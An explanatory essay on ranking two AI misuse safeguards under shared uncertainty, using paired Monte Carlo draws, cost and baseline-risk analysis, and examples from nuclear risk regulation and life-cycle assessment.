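Two of Anthropic's classifier systems had matching refusal rates in one setting, but the match did not hold on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the older system and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of a public set of conversations. On real traffic, the older system refused 0.073% of queries and the exchange classifier 0.038%, so the exchange classifier bothered honest users less.

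Ratios can also be smaller in the real world than in the laboratory. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at basic virus-related laboratory work. The median forecast of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double. Laboratory work is only one step toward an outbreak, and accidents and people who do not need AI also contribute to the risk.

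Analysts can check A's lead by repeating the paired test under meaningfully different conditions, such as with a newer AI model, an unfamiliar set of requests or more skilled testers. If A still leads, its lead is more likely to hold against real attackers. If the ranking reverses, the condition that changed should be an input to the risk model.

### Two sister nuclear plants

Risk estimates for nuclear reactors can differ widely when analysts make different assumptions. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Lochbaum (2000) compared published estimates of how often American reactors would suffer core damage. He worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry's safety record.

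The Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas and the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri share a standard design, down to the room numbers. In Callaway's risk study, flooding in Room 3101, which houses electrical equipment, was the most likely cause of core damage, but in Wolf Creek's, core damage from a flood in the same room was ten times less likely. The plants had different owners, who used different methods and assumptions.

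Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee had the same owner and the same basic design. The Tennessee Valley Authority initially estimated that core damage would occur once in 26,525 years at Sequoyah and once in 3,030 years at Watts Bar, the newer plant. Lochbaum writes in a summary that Watts Bar was originally about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but these frequencies give a factor of about nine. The authority later revised the Watts Bar estimate to once in 12,500 years, which made the plant's estimated risk about twice Sequoyah's.

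Lochbaum blames convenient adjustments, but a recalculation can also correct real errors or account for changes to the plant. Watts Bar was the riskier plant in both comparisons, yet revising a single study had cut its estimated risk to about a quarter of the earlier figure. The two final figures alone don't show how much of the remaining twofold difference between the plants came from the equipment and how much from the analysts' assumptions. To find out, one team would have to analyse both plants with the same methods, the same definition of core damage and the same failure rates for identical parts.

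## Carry the shared uncertainty through the calculation

Tests and expert estimates give the analyst a range for every input, wide for attackers and harm and narrower for the fractions that A and B remove. In the running example, an exact formula converts those ranges into the probability that A removes more risk than B, but only because every input is lognormal and the inputs are all multiplied together. Models that include deterrence, effort curves or overlap with existing safeguards usually have no such formula, so the analyst needs a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

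### The paired-draw algorithm

In a paired draw, the computer uses one simulated set of input values for both safeguards before it draws new values. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw one value for each shared input, such as the number of attempts per year.
2. Draw one value for each separate input, such as the fraction that A removes.
3. Calculate the harm that A prevents and the harm that B prevents, using the same shared values for both.
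4. Record the difference, the ratio and the winner.
5. Return to step 1 and repeat several thousand times.

The table shows four invented draws for the running example. In the first, attackers make three attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $500 million of harm, so the baseline risk is $30 million a year.

| Baseline risk | Fraction removed by A | Fraction removed by B | Prevented by A | Prevented by B | A divided by B | Winner |
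|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 0.62 | 0.44 | $18.6 million | $13.2 million | 1.41 | A |
| $800 million | 0.55 | 0.47 | $440 million | $376 million | 1.17 | A |
| $24 million | 0.53 | 0.55 | $12.7 million | $13.2 million | 0.96 | B |
| $1,200 million | 0.66 | 0.42 | $792 million | $504 million | 1.57 | A |

The baseline risk varies by a factor of 50, but the ratio stays between 0.96 and 1.57.

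In the wrong version, the analyst draws the attackers and the harm afresh for B. Moving B's results up one row has the same effect, because each of A's results is then next to a result for B from a different simulated world:

| Prevented by A | Prevented by B | A divided by B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18.6 million | $376 million | 0.05 | B |
| $440 million | $13.2 million | 33 | A |
| $12.7 million | $504 million | 0.03 | B |
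| $792 million | $13.2 million | 60 | A |

Both columns contain the same numbers as before, so the mistake shows up only when the two safeguards are compared. Over thousands of draws, A ranks better 97% of the time with paired draws and 53% with independent ones. The 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.03 to 1.73 with paired draws, and from about 0.005 to 380 with independent ones.

The effect can be smaller when less of the uncertainty is shared. Von Brömssen and Röös (2020), in *Why statistical testing and confidence intervals should not be used*, simulated the emissions of two products that shared one uncertain input. Product B had higher emissions in 1,675 of 2,000 independent draws (84%) and in 1,975 of 2,000 paired draws (99%). Charts of each product's emissions looked almost the same under both methods.

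Comparing two published intervals is the same mistake, even if each report ran its own simulation correctly. The intervals don't show which values for A go with which values for B, so a reader can only treat A and B as independent.

An analyst should therefore suspect a mistake if the intervals for A and B overlap widely, the win probability is near one half, and the interval for the ratio is far wider than the uncertainty in the two fractions could explain. These signs do not prove a mistake, because a win probability of 53% can be correct if A and B guard against different kinds of attack, as in the earlier comparison of biological weapons and hacking.

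A more conclusive test is to add an imaginary safeguard that removes exactly 90% of what A removes in every draw, because the right answer is then known. A wins every time in a correct simulation. In the running example, A would win only 51% of the time if the simulation used independent draws for the two safeguards.

### The heavier bottle

In *Uncertainty analysis in LCA using precalculated aggregated datasets*, Lesage, Mutel and colleagues (2018) did this kind of test in life-cycle assessment (LCA). They modelled a hypothetical reusable water bottle, pressed from recycled aluminium, and a heavier bottle made the same way. Every impact of the heavier bottle is larger in proportion to its mass, so it can't be the better one.

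The heavier bottle was worse in every paired draw, however small the extra mass. When the draws were independent, the results hardly separated bottles of similar mass. Even a bottle with twice the mass of the other appeared better in 23% of independent draws for one type of impact, ionising radiation, although the true figure is 0%.

The mistake is easy to make in this field because some software relies on ready-made results for materials and processes, each with its own range. Making the aluminium and pressing it both use electricity from the European grid. If that electricity is dirtier than the analyst thinks, the impact of both steps should rise for both bottles. Independent draws can assign very clean electricity to one bottle and very dirty electricity to the other, even though both use the same grid.

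If the results are roughly lognormal, a 23% error rate at twice the mass implies that the impact is uncertain by about a factor of three either way. The baseline risk in the running example is uncertain by a factor of 54. With that much shared uncertainty, a safeguard that always removed twice as much risk as another would appear to remove less in 42% of independent draws.

Drawing a shared input more than once makes the total for a single option look too certain. When Lesage and colleagues added two copies of the same uncertain quantity, using one draw for both copies gave twice the variance of separate draws, because separate highs and lows partly offset each other. Similarly, if a safeguard protects against two kinds of attack by the same criminal groups, an analyst who draws the number of groups separately for each kind will get too narrow a range for the total harm. Drawing the number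 again for a rival safeguard has the opposite effect on the comparison, making the difference between the safeguards look too uncertain.

Pairing matters less when the options differ greatly. Lesage and colleagues also compared three burgers. The beef burger had more than six times the impact of the vegetarian one on every measure and was worse in every draw, whichever method they used. The vegan and vegetarian burgers differed by less than 10% on more than half of the measures, and on those measures the method changed how often each burger had the lower impact.

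### How often the mistake changes a conclusion

Researchers have disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Yuwei Qin and Sangwon Suh produced ready-made uncertainty ranges for every entry in ecoinvent, a large LCA database, to spare users a simulation that takes about a day for 1,000 runs on a personal computer. Heijungs, Henriksson and Guinée (2017) objected in *Pre-calculated LCI systems with uncertainties cannot be used in comparative LCA* that users who drew from these ranges would ignore what the products have in common and greatly overestimate the uncertainty of a comparison. Qin and Suh replied that the effect was small and then tested it on a larger scale.

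For that test, *Does the use of pre-calculated uncertainty values change the conclusions* (Qin and Suh, 2018) compared the amount of one emission or resource, such as carbon dioxide, in each of 10,000 random pairs of entries. Qin and Suh simulated every pair 1,000 times with the ready-made ranges and 1,000 times with fully paired draws. An entry counted as better if it had the lower value in at least 90% of runs, and the result was inconclusive if neither entry did.

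The two methods led to the same conclusion for 94.7% of the pairs. For the other 5.3%, one method produced a winner and the other was inconclusive, which Qin and Suh call a moderated conclusion. When they repeated the test with 10,000 pairs of processes that all produce electricity, the share of moderated conclusions rose to 10.5%. Lowering the required win rate to 70% reduced the two shares to 2.7% and 5.5%. The two methods did not produce opposite winners for any of the 20,000 pairs.

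The absence of reversals is less reassuring than it sounds, because independent draws usually do harm by making a clear winner look like a tie. They add noise that favours neither option, which pulls the win probability towards 50% but, in a lognormal model, never past it. In the running example, the win probability falls from 97% to 53%, which would count as a moderated conclusion at a required win rate of 70% or 90%.

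Random pairs are also a mild test, because two processes picked from the whole database probably have less in common than two that a buyer would seriously compare. The error rate doubled when both processes produced electricity. A and B face the same attackers and the same potential harm, and nearly all the uncertainty in their results is shared. Qin and Suh themselves advise against using the shortcut to claim that one product narrowly beats a competitor. For two slightly different designs of one product, they recommend leaving out the direct inputs that the designs share, which is another way to cancel them.

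They also point out that a database entry may be an average over many factories, and the makers of two products may buy from different ones, so separate draws can be more realistic than one shared draw. Similarly, if safeguards A and B guard against different groups, the average number of attempts per attacker should be drawn separately for each.

For a comparison like that of A and B, though, the objection by Heijungs and colleagues is stronger. The argument for the shortcut was that it saves computing time, but a misuse model with a dozen inputs can run thousands of paired draws in seconds.

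When a model is slow to run, Lesage and colleagues offer a better shortcut. They ran the full simulation once and stored the draws in order, so that the five-hundredth result for every product came from the same simulated world. Anyone can then combine the stored results row by row. For the beef burger, this took 0.014 seconds for 10,000 draws. A team that estimates the effect of one AI safeguard could publish its file of draws instead of only an interval. Another team could then add a second safeguard and compare the two in the same simulated worlds.

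### Keep each expert's estimates together

When the ranges come from experts, the analyst should draw every factor from one expert at a time, as Murray and colleagues do in their cybercrime study. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing factors from different experts would lose that connection.

Mixing estimates from different experts changes the win probability. The three invented experts each estimated the harm prevented by both safeguards, and A wins in all three cases when both estimates come from the same expert. If the analyst picks an expert for A and then picks again for B, B wins in three of the nine possible combinations.

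The cybercrime study also gives a reason to be careful with averages. In two of its nine models (espionage by the best state hackers and ransomware against large firms), expected harm was lower when attackers had the AI of late 2025 than when they had none. Murray and colleagues think two causes combined. The simulated experts wrote that current AI tools would hinder or mislead these attackers. They also often gave much narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if the central estimate stays the same.

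The second effect can be large. If harm per success has a median of $1 billion and is uncertain by a factor of 10 either way, its average on a lognormal curve is about $2.7 billion, because rare, very high values raise the average. If the factor is only three, the average is about $1.25 billion, which is less than half as much, although the median is still $1 billion.

A comparison of safeguards could go wrong in the same way if one panel estimated harm per success under A and a more confident panel did so under B. B would seem to leave less harm only because its panel gave a narrower range. Using the same draw of harm per success for both safeguards prevents this.

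A related problem is that the study's error bars divide the range of risk with AI by the average risk without it. Suppose the risk without AI is equally likely to be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion, and AI exactly doubles it. The average without AI is $370 million. Dividing the three doubled values by that average gives 0.05, 0.54 and 5.4, whereas dividing each by the matching risk without AI gives 2 every time.

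Changing the chart would not have been enough to calculate the factor this way. The experts estimated each input's level with AI, not how many times AI would multiply it, so the analyst would need a rule linking each level with AI to a level without it. Asking experts directly for the multiplier would provide that link.

### Two reasons to use the same draws

Simulation specialists have long used the same random draws for two options for a different reason: to reduce noise in the estimated difference between them. This technique is called common random numbers. *Comparative Monte Carlo* (Pizzol, 2024), a tutorial on comparing products, lists smaller variance and shorter computing time among the benefits of common draws.

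In the running example, A prevents roughly $280 million a year more than B on average. The standard error of that average is about $60 million after 10,000 paired draws, but about $270 million after 10,000 independent draws, nearly as large as the gap. Independent draws still converge on the right average, because the average of a difference equals the difference between the averages whether or not the draws are correlated. However, matching the precision of paired draws would take about 19 times as many runs.

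More runs will not correct the win probability, however, because with independent draws it settles at 53%. The win probability and the interval for the ratio depend on whether A and B face the same attackers, so the purpose of a common draw here is to represent the one unknown number of attackers that both would face.

Confusing these two purposes can also make a ranking look too certain. Most programs generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If an analyst runs the same model for A and then for B with the same seed, the program will usually pair every input, including the separate ones. Whenever A's fraction is near the top of its range, B's will be too. In the running example, the ratio would be 1.33 in every draw, and A would rank first in 100% of draws instead of 97%. Von Brömssen and Röös warn that pairing inputs just to remove variation severely understates the uncertainty.

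### Why significance tests mislead

Some analysts run a statistical significance test on the simulated results. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the options were equal. This p-value depends heavily on how many simulations the analyst runs.

In Pizzol's tutorial, an invented plant-based product had a lower carbon footprint than an alternative in 63 of 100 paired draws. The alternative was better in the other 37, but a standard test of the average difference gave a p-value of about 0.00006. The average difference was 20 kg of carbon dioxide, with a standard deviation of 48 kg between draws. With the same average and spread, ten draws would give a p-value of about 0.2 and 10,000 draws would give one of practically zero, even though the extra draws would add no information about either product.

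A p-value can be tiny even when the options are identical. Heijungs (2019), in *On the number of Monte Carlo runs in comparative probabilistic LCA*, generated 16 measurements for each of two products with the same true impact. A test on the measurements correctly found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.67). He then used the two sample averages, which differed slightly by chance, as inputs to a simulation with 100,000 runs per product. A test on the simulated results gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶, because the runs removed the simulation noise but not the error in the inputs.

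A wrongly built comparison of safeguards can also pass such a test. After 10,000 independent draws in the running example, the win probability of 53% would be more than six standard errors above 50%. The analyst could report a highly significant lead for A even though the 53% is wrong.

The critics disagree about the remedy. Heijungs suggests limiting the number of runs to the number of measurements behind the inputs, which is 16 in his example. Von Brömssen and Röös reject this because simulated results are not observations of the world, so no number of runs can make a significance test on them valid. They recommend describing the results instead, for example by reporting the share of runs each option wins, since that share does not systematically rise or fall as runs are added.

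Their advice is better for comparing safeguards. Limiting the runs to 16 would add simulation noise in the hope that it roughly matched the error in the inputs. The analyst can instead represent that error directly by drawing each fraction from a range wide enough to include the uncertainty from the test. Significance tests are still useful for real observations, such as the paired red-team test with 1,000 requests.

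With 10,000 paired draws, the simulation error in a win probability of 97% is less than 0.2 percentage points. Uncertainty in the inputs matters far more, so beyond a few thousand draws, improving the estimates of the fractions is a better use of the analyst's time than running more draws.

### What to report

A report on the comparison should give at least four things:

- the median ratio of the two risk reductions
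- the 90% interval for that ratio
- the win probability, meaning the share of paired draws in which A removes more risk
- the inputs that the analyst treated as shared, with a reason for each

For the running example, the report could read: "A removes 1.33 times as much risk as B (90% interval 1.03 to 1.73) and removes more in 97% of paired draws. We treated attempts, chance of success and harm per success as shared, because attackers cannot tell which safeguard is running and both protect the same system."

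The win probability is not enough without the ratio, because it does not measure the size of the difference. A bottle that is 1% heavier than another is worse in 100% of paired draws, although the difference hardly matters. Mendoza Beltran, Prado and colleagues (2018), in *Quantified uncertainties in comparative Life Cycle Assessment*, criticise counting wins for this reason. They also warn that ignoring shared uncertainties can lead to incorrect recommendations.

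The median ratio is better than the average ratio because it gives the same comparison whichever option is the denominator. In Pizzol's 100 draws, dividing the alternative's footprint by the original's gives an average of 1.17, so the alternative looks 17% worse. Dividing the other way gives an average of 0.91, so it looks about 10% worse. The medians are 1.15 and 0.87, and both mean that the alternative is 15% worse.

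Listing the shared inputs lets readers disagree with one of them without rejecting the whole comparison. A reader who thinks B would deter some attackers can give each safeguard its own number of attempts, keep the rest of the model, and see whether A still ranks higher.

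## Decide what the ranking can settle

Suppose an analyst reports that safeguard A removes 1.33 times as much risk as safeguard B and ranks first in 97% of paired draws. These results are enough for some decisions but barely help with others.

| Decision | What the developer needs to know | Baseline risk needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two equally costly safeguards to adopt | The order of A and B | No |
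| Which safeguard removes more risk per dollar | The ratio of the two reductions, and both costs | No |
| Whether either safeguard is worth its cost | The harm each one prevents, and both costs | Yes |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The harm that remains, and a limit to compare it with | Yes |

Suppose the developer would give up as much overall for A as for B, including engineers' time, computing power and the honest users who leave after a refusal. If the developer is going to adopt one of them, A is the better choice whatever the baseline risk is.

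### Adding costs to the example

Now suppose A costs $12 million a year, B costs $8 million, and the developer can adopt only one. To keep the arithmetic simple, fix the fractions removed at their medians, 0.60 for A and 0.45 for B.

Each million dollars spent on A removes 5% of the baseline risk, and each million spent on B removes 5.6%. B therefore removes more risk per dollar at any baseline. This matters when one budget has to cover several systems. With $24 million, a developer could put A on two systems or B on three. If every system has the same baseline risk R, A removes 1.2R in total and B removes 1.35R. For a single system, the safeguard that removes more risk per dollar may not be the better choice, because the $4 million saved by choosing B may have no equally good use.

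The ranking by reduction per dollar is also less certain than the ranking by reduction alone. B leads per dollar by a factor of only 1.125, and when the fractions again vary over their original ranges, B is ahead in 77% of draws even if both costs are known exactly.

To find out whether either safeguard is worth its cost, the analyst subtracts that cost from the harm the safeguard prevents to get its net benefit.

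| Baseline risk per year | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | −$6 million | −$3.5 million | Neither |
| $20 million | $0 | $1 million | B |
| $100 million | $48 million | $37 million | A |
| $1.9 billion | $1,128 million | $847 million | A |

B removes 0.45 of the baseline R and costs $8 million, so it pays for itself once R exceeds $17.8 million. A removes a further 0.15 of R for an extra $4 million, so it becomes the better choice once R exceeds $26.7 million. If R has a median of $100 million and is uncertain by a factor of 54 either way, the probability that doing nothing is best is 24%, compared with 5% for B and 71% for A.

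A developer that wants the highest average net benefit can choose before it knows which case is true. At the average baseline, about $1.9 billion a year, A is by far the best option. Adopting A when it should have done nothing would cost at most $12 million a year, whereas doing nothing when the baseline is at the top of its 90% interval, $5.4 billion, would forgo $3.2 billion.

An average like this is somewhat suspect because about 78% of it comes from the worst 5% of cases, which analysts know least about. In this example, the conclusion holds even if those cases contribute nothing, because the average baseline would then be about $410 million, still 15 times the level at which A overtakes B.

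### Why the baseline returns

The net benefit of A minus that of B is

R × (eA − eB) − (cA − cB)

where cA and cB are the costs. R multiplies the harm prevented but not the costs, so it no longer drops out of the sign. A is better than B only if R is larger than (cA − cB) / (eA − eB). If the costs are equal, their difference is zero and the sign depends only on the fractions again.

The same thing would happen to the buyer choosing between two cars priced in dollars if the cheaper car needed a €5,000 modification before it could be driven in Europe. Its lower price saved €4,000 at the lower exchange rate and €6,000 at the higher one, so which car is cheaper overall would depend on the exchange rate.

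*Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a review of nuclear safety studies by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives a real example. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had estimated the yearly risk of early deaths from a reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, before and after some modifications. It gave each estimate as three dollar figures, because the effects of an accident and their dollar value were both uncertain.

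| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk per year before the modifications | $21,000 | $70,000 | $350,000 |
| Risk per year after the modifications | $4,440 | $14,800 | $74,000 |
| Yearly saving | $16,560 | $55,200 | $276,000 |
| Share of the risk removed | 79% | 79% | 79% |

The share removed is 79% in every column, while the saving varies by a factor of 17. If the modifications had cost $50,000 a year, they would have been worthwhile on the medium and high estimates but not on the low one. The share is constant because these three versions leave out any uncertainty about how well the modifications worked, not because anybody knew the share exactly.

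### Rules that need an absolute figure

A regulator may want to know whether a system is safe enough, regardless of how its safeguard compares with another. The example safety case described earlier is meant to answer this question, since its uplift model compares the yearly risk with a fixed limit.

The earlier example set a limit of $50 million of remaining harm a year. A leaves 0.40 of the baseline, so it meets the limit if the baseline is no more than $125 million, which has a probability of 54%. B leaves 0.55, so the baseline must be no more than $91 million, which has a probability of 48%. In only about 5% of cases, then, does the choice between A and B decide whether the system passes. In the rest, both pass or both fail.

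If the regulator wants 95% confidence, the limit must hold even at a baseline of $5.4 billion, so a safeguard would have to remove more than 99% of the risk. A developer without such a safeguard would need evidence that the baseline is much lower. A convincing upper bound would be enough, even without a good central estimate. For A, that bound is $125 million. For biological misuse, even an upper bound may be impossible to establish at present, because Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence could not support a numerical threshold.

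A regulator could avoid estimating the baseline by setting a relative rule, such as requiring every new safeguard to remove at least as much risk as a named reference safeguard. Paired tests could show whether a developer complies. The rule would stop protection from getting worse, but it could not show that the reference safeguard was good enough.

British law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the courts have taken this to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The test favours safety, because a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still required. But the test compares money with harm, so applying it requires the baseline.

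The law gives no number for "grossly". Suppose a cost is grossly disproportionate when it is more than three times the harm prevented. The developer could then refuse the extra $4 million for A over B only if the baseline was below $8.9 million, instead of $26.7 million. The probability of a baseline that low is 16%, down from 29%. With a multiplier of ten, it is 7%. A strong preference for safety makes the exact baseline less important, but A is still not required if the baseline is low enough.

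### What nuclear regulators ask for

Nuclear regulators have faced these questions since the 1970s. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* explains the method they use. Analysts trace the sequences of failures that could follow an event such as a broken pipe, estimate how often each sequence would damage the reactor core, and add the results to get the core damage frequency. In later stages, they estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm.

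In 1985 GAO judged that the NRC was making reasonable use of these studies, but warned the agency not to base decisions solely or mainly on their final numbers. GAO approved of using the studies to sort safety issues into broad classes of importance and to compare alternative remedies. The two uses it objected to both require an absolute figure.

Converting risk reductions into dollars to compare them with costs added a disputed price to the most uncertain part of the study. The values given for a fatal cancer in NRC documents and testimony included $100,000, $1 million and $10 million. GAO argued that the main benefit of the exercise was to show the relative risk of alternative actions, which did not require putting a price on the risk.

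The other was checking plants strictly against a numerical safety goal. The NRC had proposed that a large core melt should normally be less likely than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. GAO pointed to two plants with the same central estimate of one in 2,500, each uncertain by a factor of ten either way. The true figure could be one in 250 for one plant and one in 25,000 for the other, so nobody could tell which plant, if either, met the goal.

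The Big Rock Point plant in Michigan shows how much a relative result can settle. Regulations required an extra safety valve, and the owner proposed a testing programme instead. GAO gives the owner's estimates in person-rems, a unit of total radiation dose across everyone exposed.

| | Extra valve | Testing programme |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed per year | 33.8 person-rems | 20.2 person-rems |
| Cost | $150,000 | $4,000 |
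| Risk removed per year for each $1,000 | 0.23 person-rems | 5.05 person-rems |

The valve removed 1.7 times as much risk as testing, but testing removed 22 times as much risk per dollar. If the study had overstated both reductions by a factor of ten, neither ratio would have changed. The NRC's staff accepted the testing programme, with some additional conditions.

It is harder to say whether the valve was worth its extra cost. It removed 13.6 person-rems a year more than testing did and cost $146,000 more. At $1,000 per person-rem, the value in the NRC's proposed safety goals, and without discounting later years, the valve would have taken 11 years to repay the difference. If the study had overstated the risk tenfold, it would have taken more than a century. This uncertainty gives some support to GAO's objection to dollar values, but the staff could not entirely avoid valuing the extra protection,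 because rejecting the valve implies that the protection was worth less than it cost.

### When the NRC asks for the total

The NRC later wrote the distinction between a change in risk and its total level into its rules. Plant owners who want to change the terms of their licence follow Regulatory Guide 1.174, whose third revision dates from 2018. In it, the NRC asks for more information about the total as the added risk grows:

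| Effect of the change on core damage frequency, per reactor-year | What the owner must show about the total |
|---|---|
| A clear decrease | Nothing |
| An increase of less than 1 in a million | Nothing, unless there are signs that the total is well above 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase of 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | That the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| An increase of more than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC would not normally consider the change |

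A similar scale, with limits ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early. The NRC treats the limits as approximate and also considers safety margins and whether several independent layers of protection remain.

To show a clear decrease in risk, an owner has to establish only that risk goes down, not by how much. According to the guide, owners should generally be able to do this by understanding what the change affects, without a detailed calculation. The limits for increases are absolute amounts, so the size of an increase matters. Suppose an owner calculates an increase of 5 in 10 million, but every accident it considers starts ten times as often as it assumed. The true increase is then 5 in a million, and the owner should have had to show the plant's total risk. An error that applies equally to the plant before and after the change cannot turn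 an increase into a decrease, but it can move the change into a different row of the table.

In the guide, the NRC also expects fewer doubtful modelling assumptions to matter when a decision requires only the change in risk, since the change affects only part of the model. Risks that the study leaves out, such as some earthquakes or fires, drop out of the difference if the owner can show that the change does not affect them, as background risk does, but they still count towards the total.

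The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson et al., 2017) also distinguishes total risk from the change in risk. It gives one procedure for decisions with a single limit and another for decisions that depend on both quantities. In the second kind, an assumption can be harmless for the change and still push the total over its limit, so the analyst has to check both.

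### Are relative results really more reliable?

Many people in the nuclear field have trusted risk studies more for comparisons than for absolute risk figures. GAO reported that most experts considered the studies effective for finding the relative risk of a plant's systems and for evaluating alternative actions. The acting head of the NRC's risk analysis division told GAO that the magnitude of the final numbers was the method's weakest element. In a 1979 statement quoted by the critic Devanney, the NRC said it did not regard the overall risk figure in its own Reactor Safety Study as reliable.

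Some people doubted that relative results were safer. A representative of the Union of Concerned Scientists told GAO that the studies' quantitative results, including the comparative ones, were so uncertain as to be essentially useless to a regulator. Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear miscalculation* reports a concern that regulating by calculated relative risk, instead of by specific rules, could lead to unsafe outcomes. In a survey in 2000, 60% of the NRC staff who responded expected the new approach to reduce safety margins. They were predicting how the industry would use the numbers, which is little evidence of whether the comparisons are accurate.

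The NRC raises a more technical objection in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Analysts often save work by making more cautious estimates for minor hazards than for major ones, and the NRC warns that this is a particular concern for measures of relative importance. Suppose that internal failures really contribute 4 units of risk and fires 2, but a cautious analyst puts fires at 10. The estimated total is 14 instead of 6, which is too high by a factor of 2.3, and fires wrongly rank above internal failures. The error doesn't cancel in the comparison because the caution was applied to only one of the hazards.

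Critics often cite a disagreement between the NRC and plant owners. When inspectors find a serious fault, both sides calculate how much it added to the core damage frequency. Devanney shows five such faults and writes that none of the pairs of estimates match within a factor of ten. His source, Lochbaum's presentation *Atomic Speedometers* (2015), compares twelve pairs by converting them to driving speeds. With the owner's estimate set at 55 miles an hour, the NRC's ranges from 110 to 42,853, or from 2 to about 780 times the owner's. The NRC's estimate is more than ten times the owner's in six of the twelve cases, so Devanney's claim holds for the five faults in his chart but not for the full list.

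The list needs some care. In a 2017 follow-up, Lochbaum gave a factor of two for a fault at the Palo Verde plant, but his earlier table implies 6.6. He also looked only at faults the NRC had placed in its two most serious classes. The list would therefore leave out faults that the NRC rated low and the owner rated high, which may partly explain why the NRC's figure is always larger.

Even so, a gap of several hundredfold is hard to dismiss. Each estimate is already the difference in risk between a plant with the fault and the same plant without it. Both sides agree that the faults increased the risk but disagree about how much. Lochbaum concludes that the NRC's chart of total risk against added risk is useless, because the two sides would place the same fault in different regions of it. This is a serious criticism of the limits on increases, but it does not apply to the rule for clear decreases,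 which uses only the sign of the change.

The list also shows when a ranking would fail. The two sides would put the faults in the same order if the NRC's figure were always ten times the owner's, but the ratio varies from 2 to 780. Two faults that look equally serious in the owners' studies could therefore differ by a factor of nearly 400 in the NRC's. There is less reason to expect the errors to cancel here than with A and B, because these faults occurred in different systems, often at different plants.

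### Where further research should go

Drouin and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a pump fails this year. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often pumps of that type fail. Research can reduce only epistemic uncertainty, and it is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision.

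An analyst can estimate what it is worth to learn the true value of an input by calculating how much better the developer would do, on average, if it knew that value before choosing. In the running example, the developer would choose A without further research. Learning the baseline would change that choice only if the baseline were below $26.7 million, and the change would then save at most $12 million a year. Averaged over all possible baselines, the information is worth about $1.9 million a year.

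The table compares this with the value of learning both fractions exactly, using their original 90% ranges. It assumes the developer wants the highest average net benefit.

| Yearly costs | Choice without research | Value of knowing the baseline, per year | Value of knowing both fractions, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million each, and the developer must adopt one | A | $0 | $2.0 million |
| A $12 million, B $8 million | A | $1.9 million | $2.2 million |
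| A $1.2 billion, B $800 million | B | About $820 million | About $30 million |

The baseline is equally uncertain in all three rows. When the costs are equal, learning the baseline is worth nothing, and all the research should go to the separate inputs. When the costs are low, research on the baseline is worth about as much as research on the separate inputs, and it would be worth more if the average baseline were somewhat lower. When the costs are a hundred times higher, the break-even baselines are close to the average baseline, so the shared inputs matter most. Real research would be worth less than these figures because it never gives an exact answer.

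When the question is whether the remaining risk is below a limit, research should nearly always start with the shared inputs. If the fraction of risk that A removes rises from 0.50 to 0.72, its full range, the remaining risk falls from 0.50 to 0.28 of the baseline. That is a change of less than a factor of two, and the baseline is far more uncertain than that.

Research on the shared inputs can be slow to help with the decision, because there are several of them. If the developer learned that there were exactly ten attempts a year, the baseline would still be uncertain by a factor of 26, and the probability that doing nothing is best would fall only from 24% to 19%. It may be easier to find a lower bound for the whole baseline. To justify A's extra cost, the developer only has to show that the baseline is above $26.7 million, and evidence of one plausible route to that much expected harm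 would be enough.

Sometimes a developer can make the uncertainty irrelevant instead of reducing it. The NRC suggests that plant owners design changes so that the major sources of uncertainty do not affect the decision. In the running example, the developer could look for a cheaper way to run A. If A's cost fell from $12 million to $10.7 million a year, A would remove as much risk per dollar as B. It would become the better choice above a baseline of $17.8 million, the same baseline at which B starts to pay for itself, so B would never be the best choice. The developer would still need the baseline to decide whether to adopt any safeguard, but not to choose between A and B.
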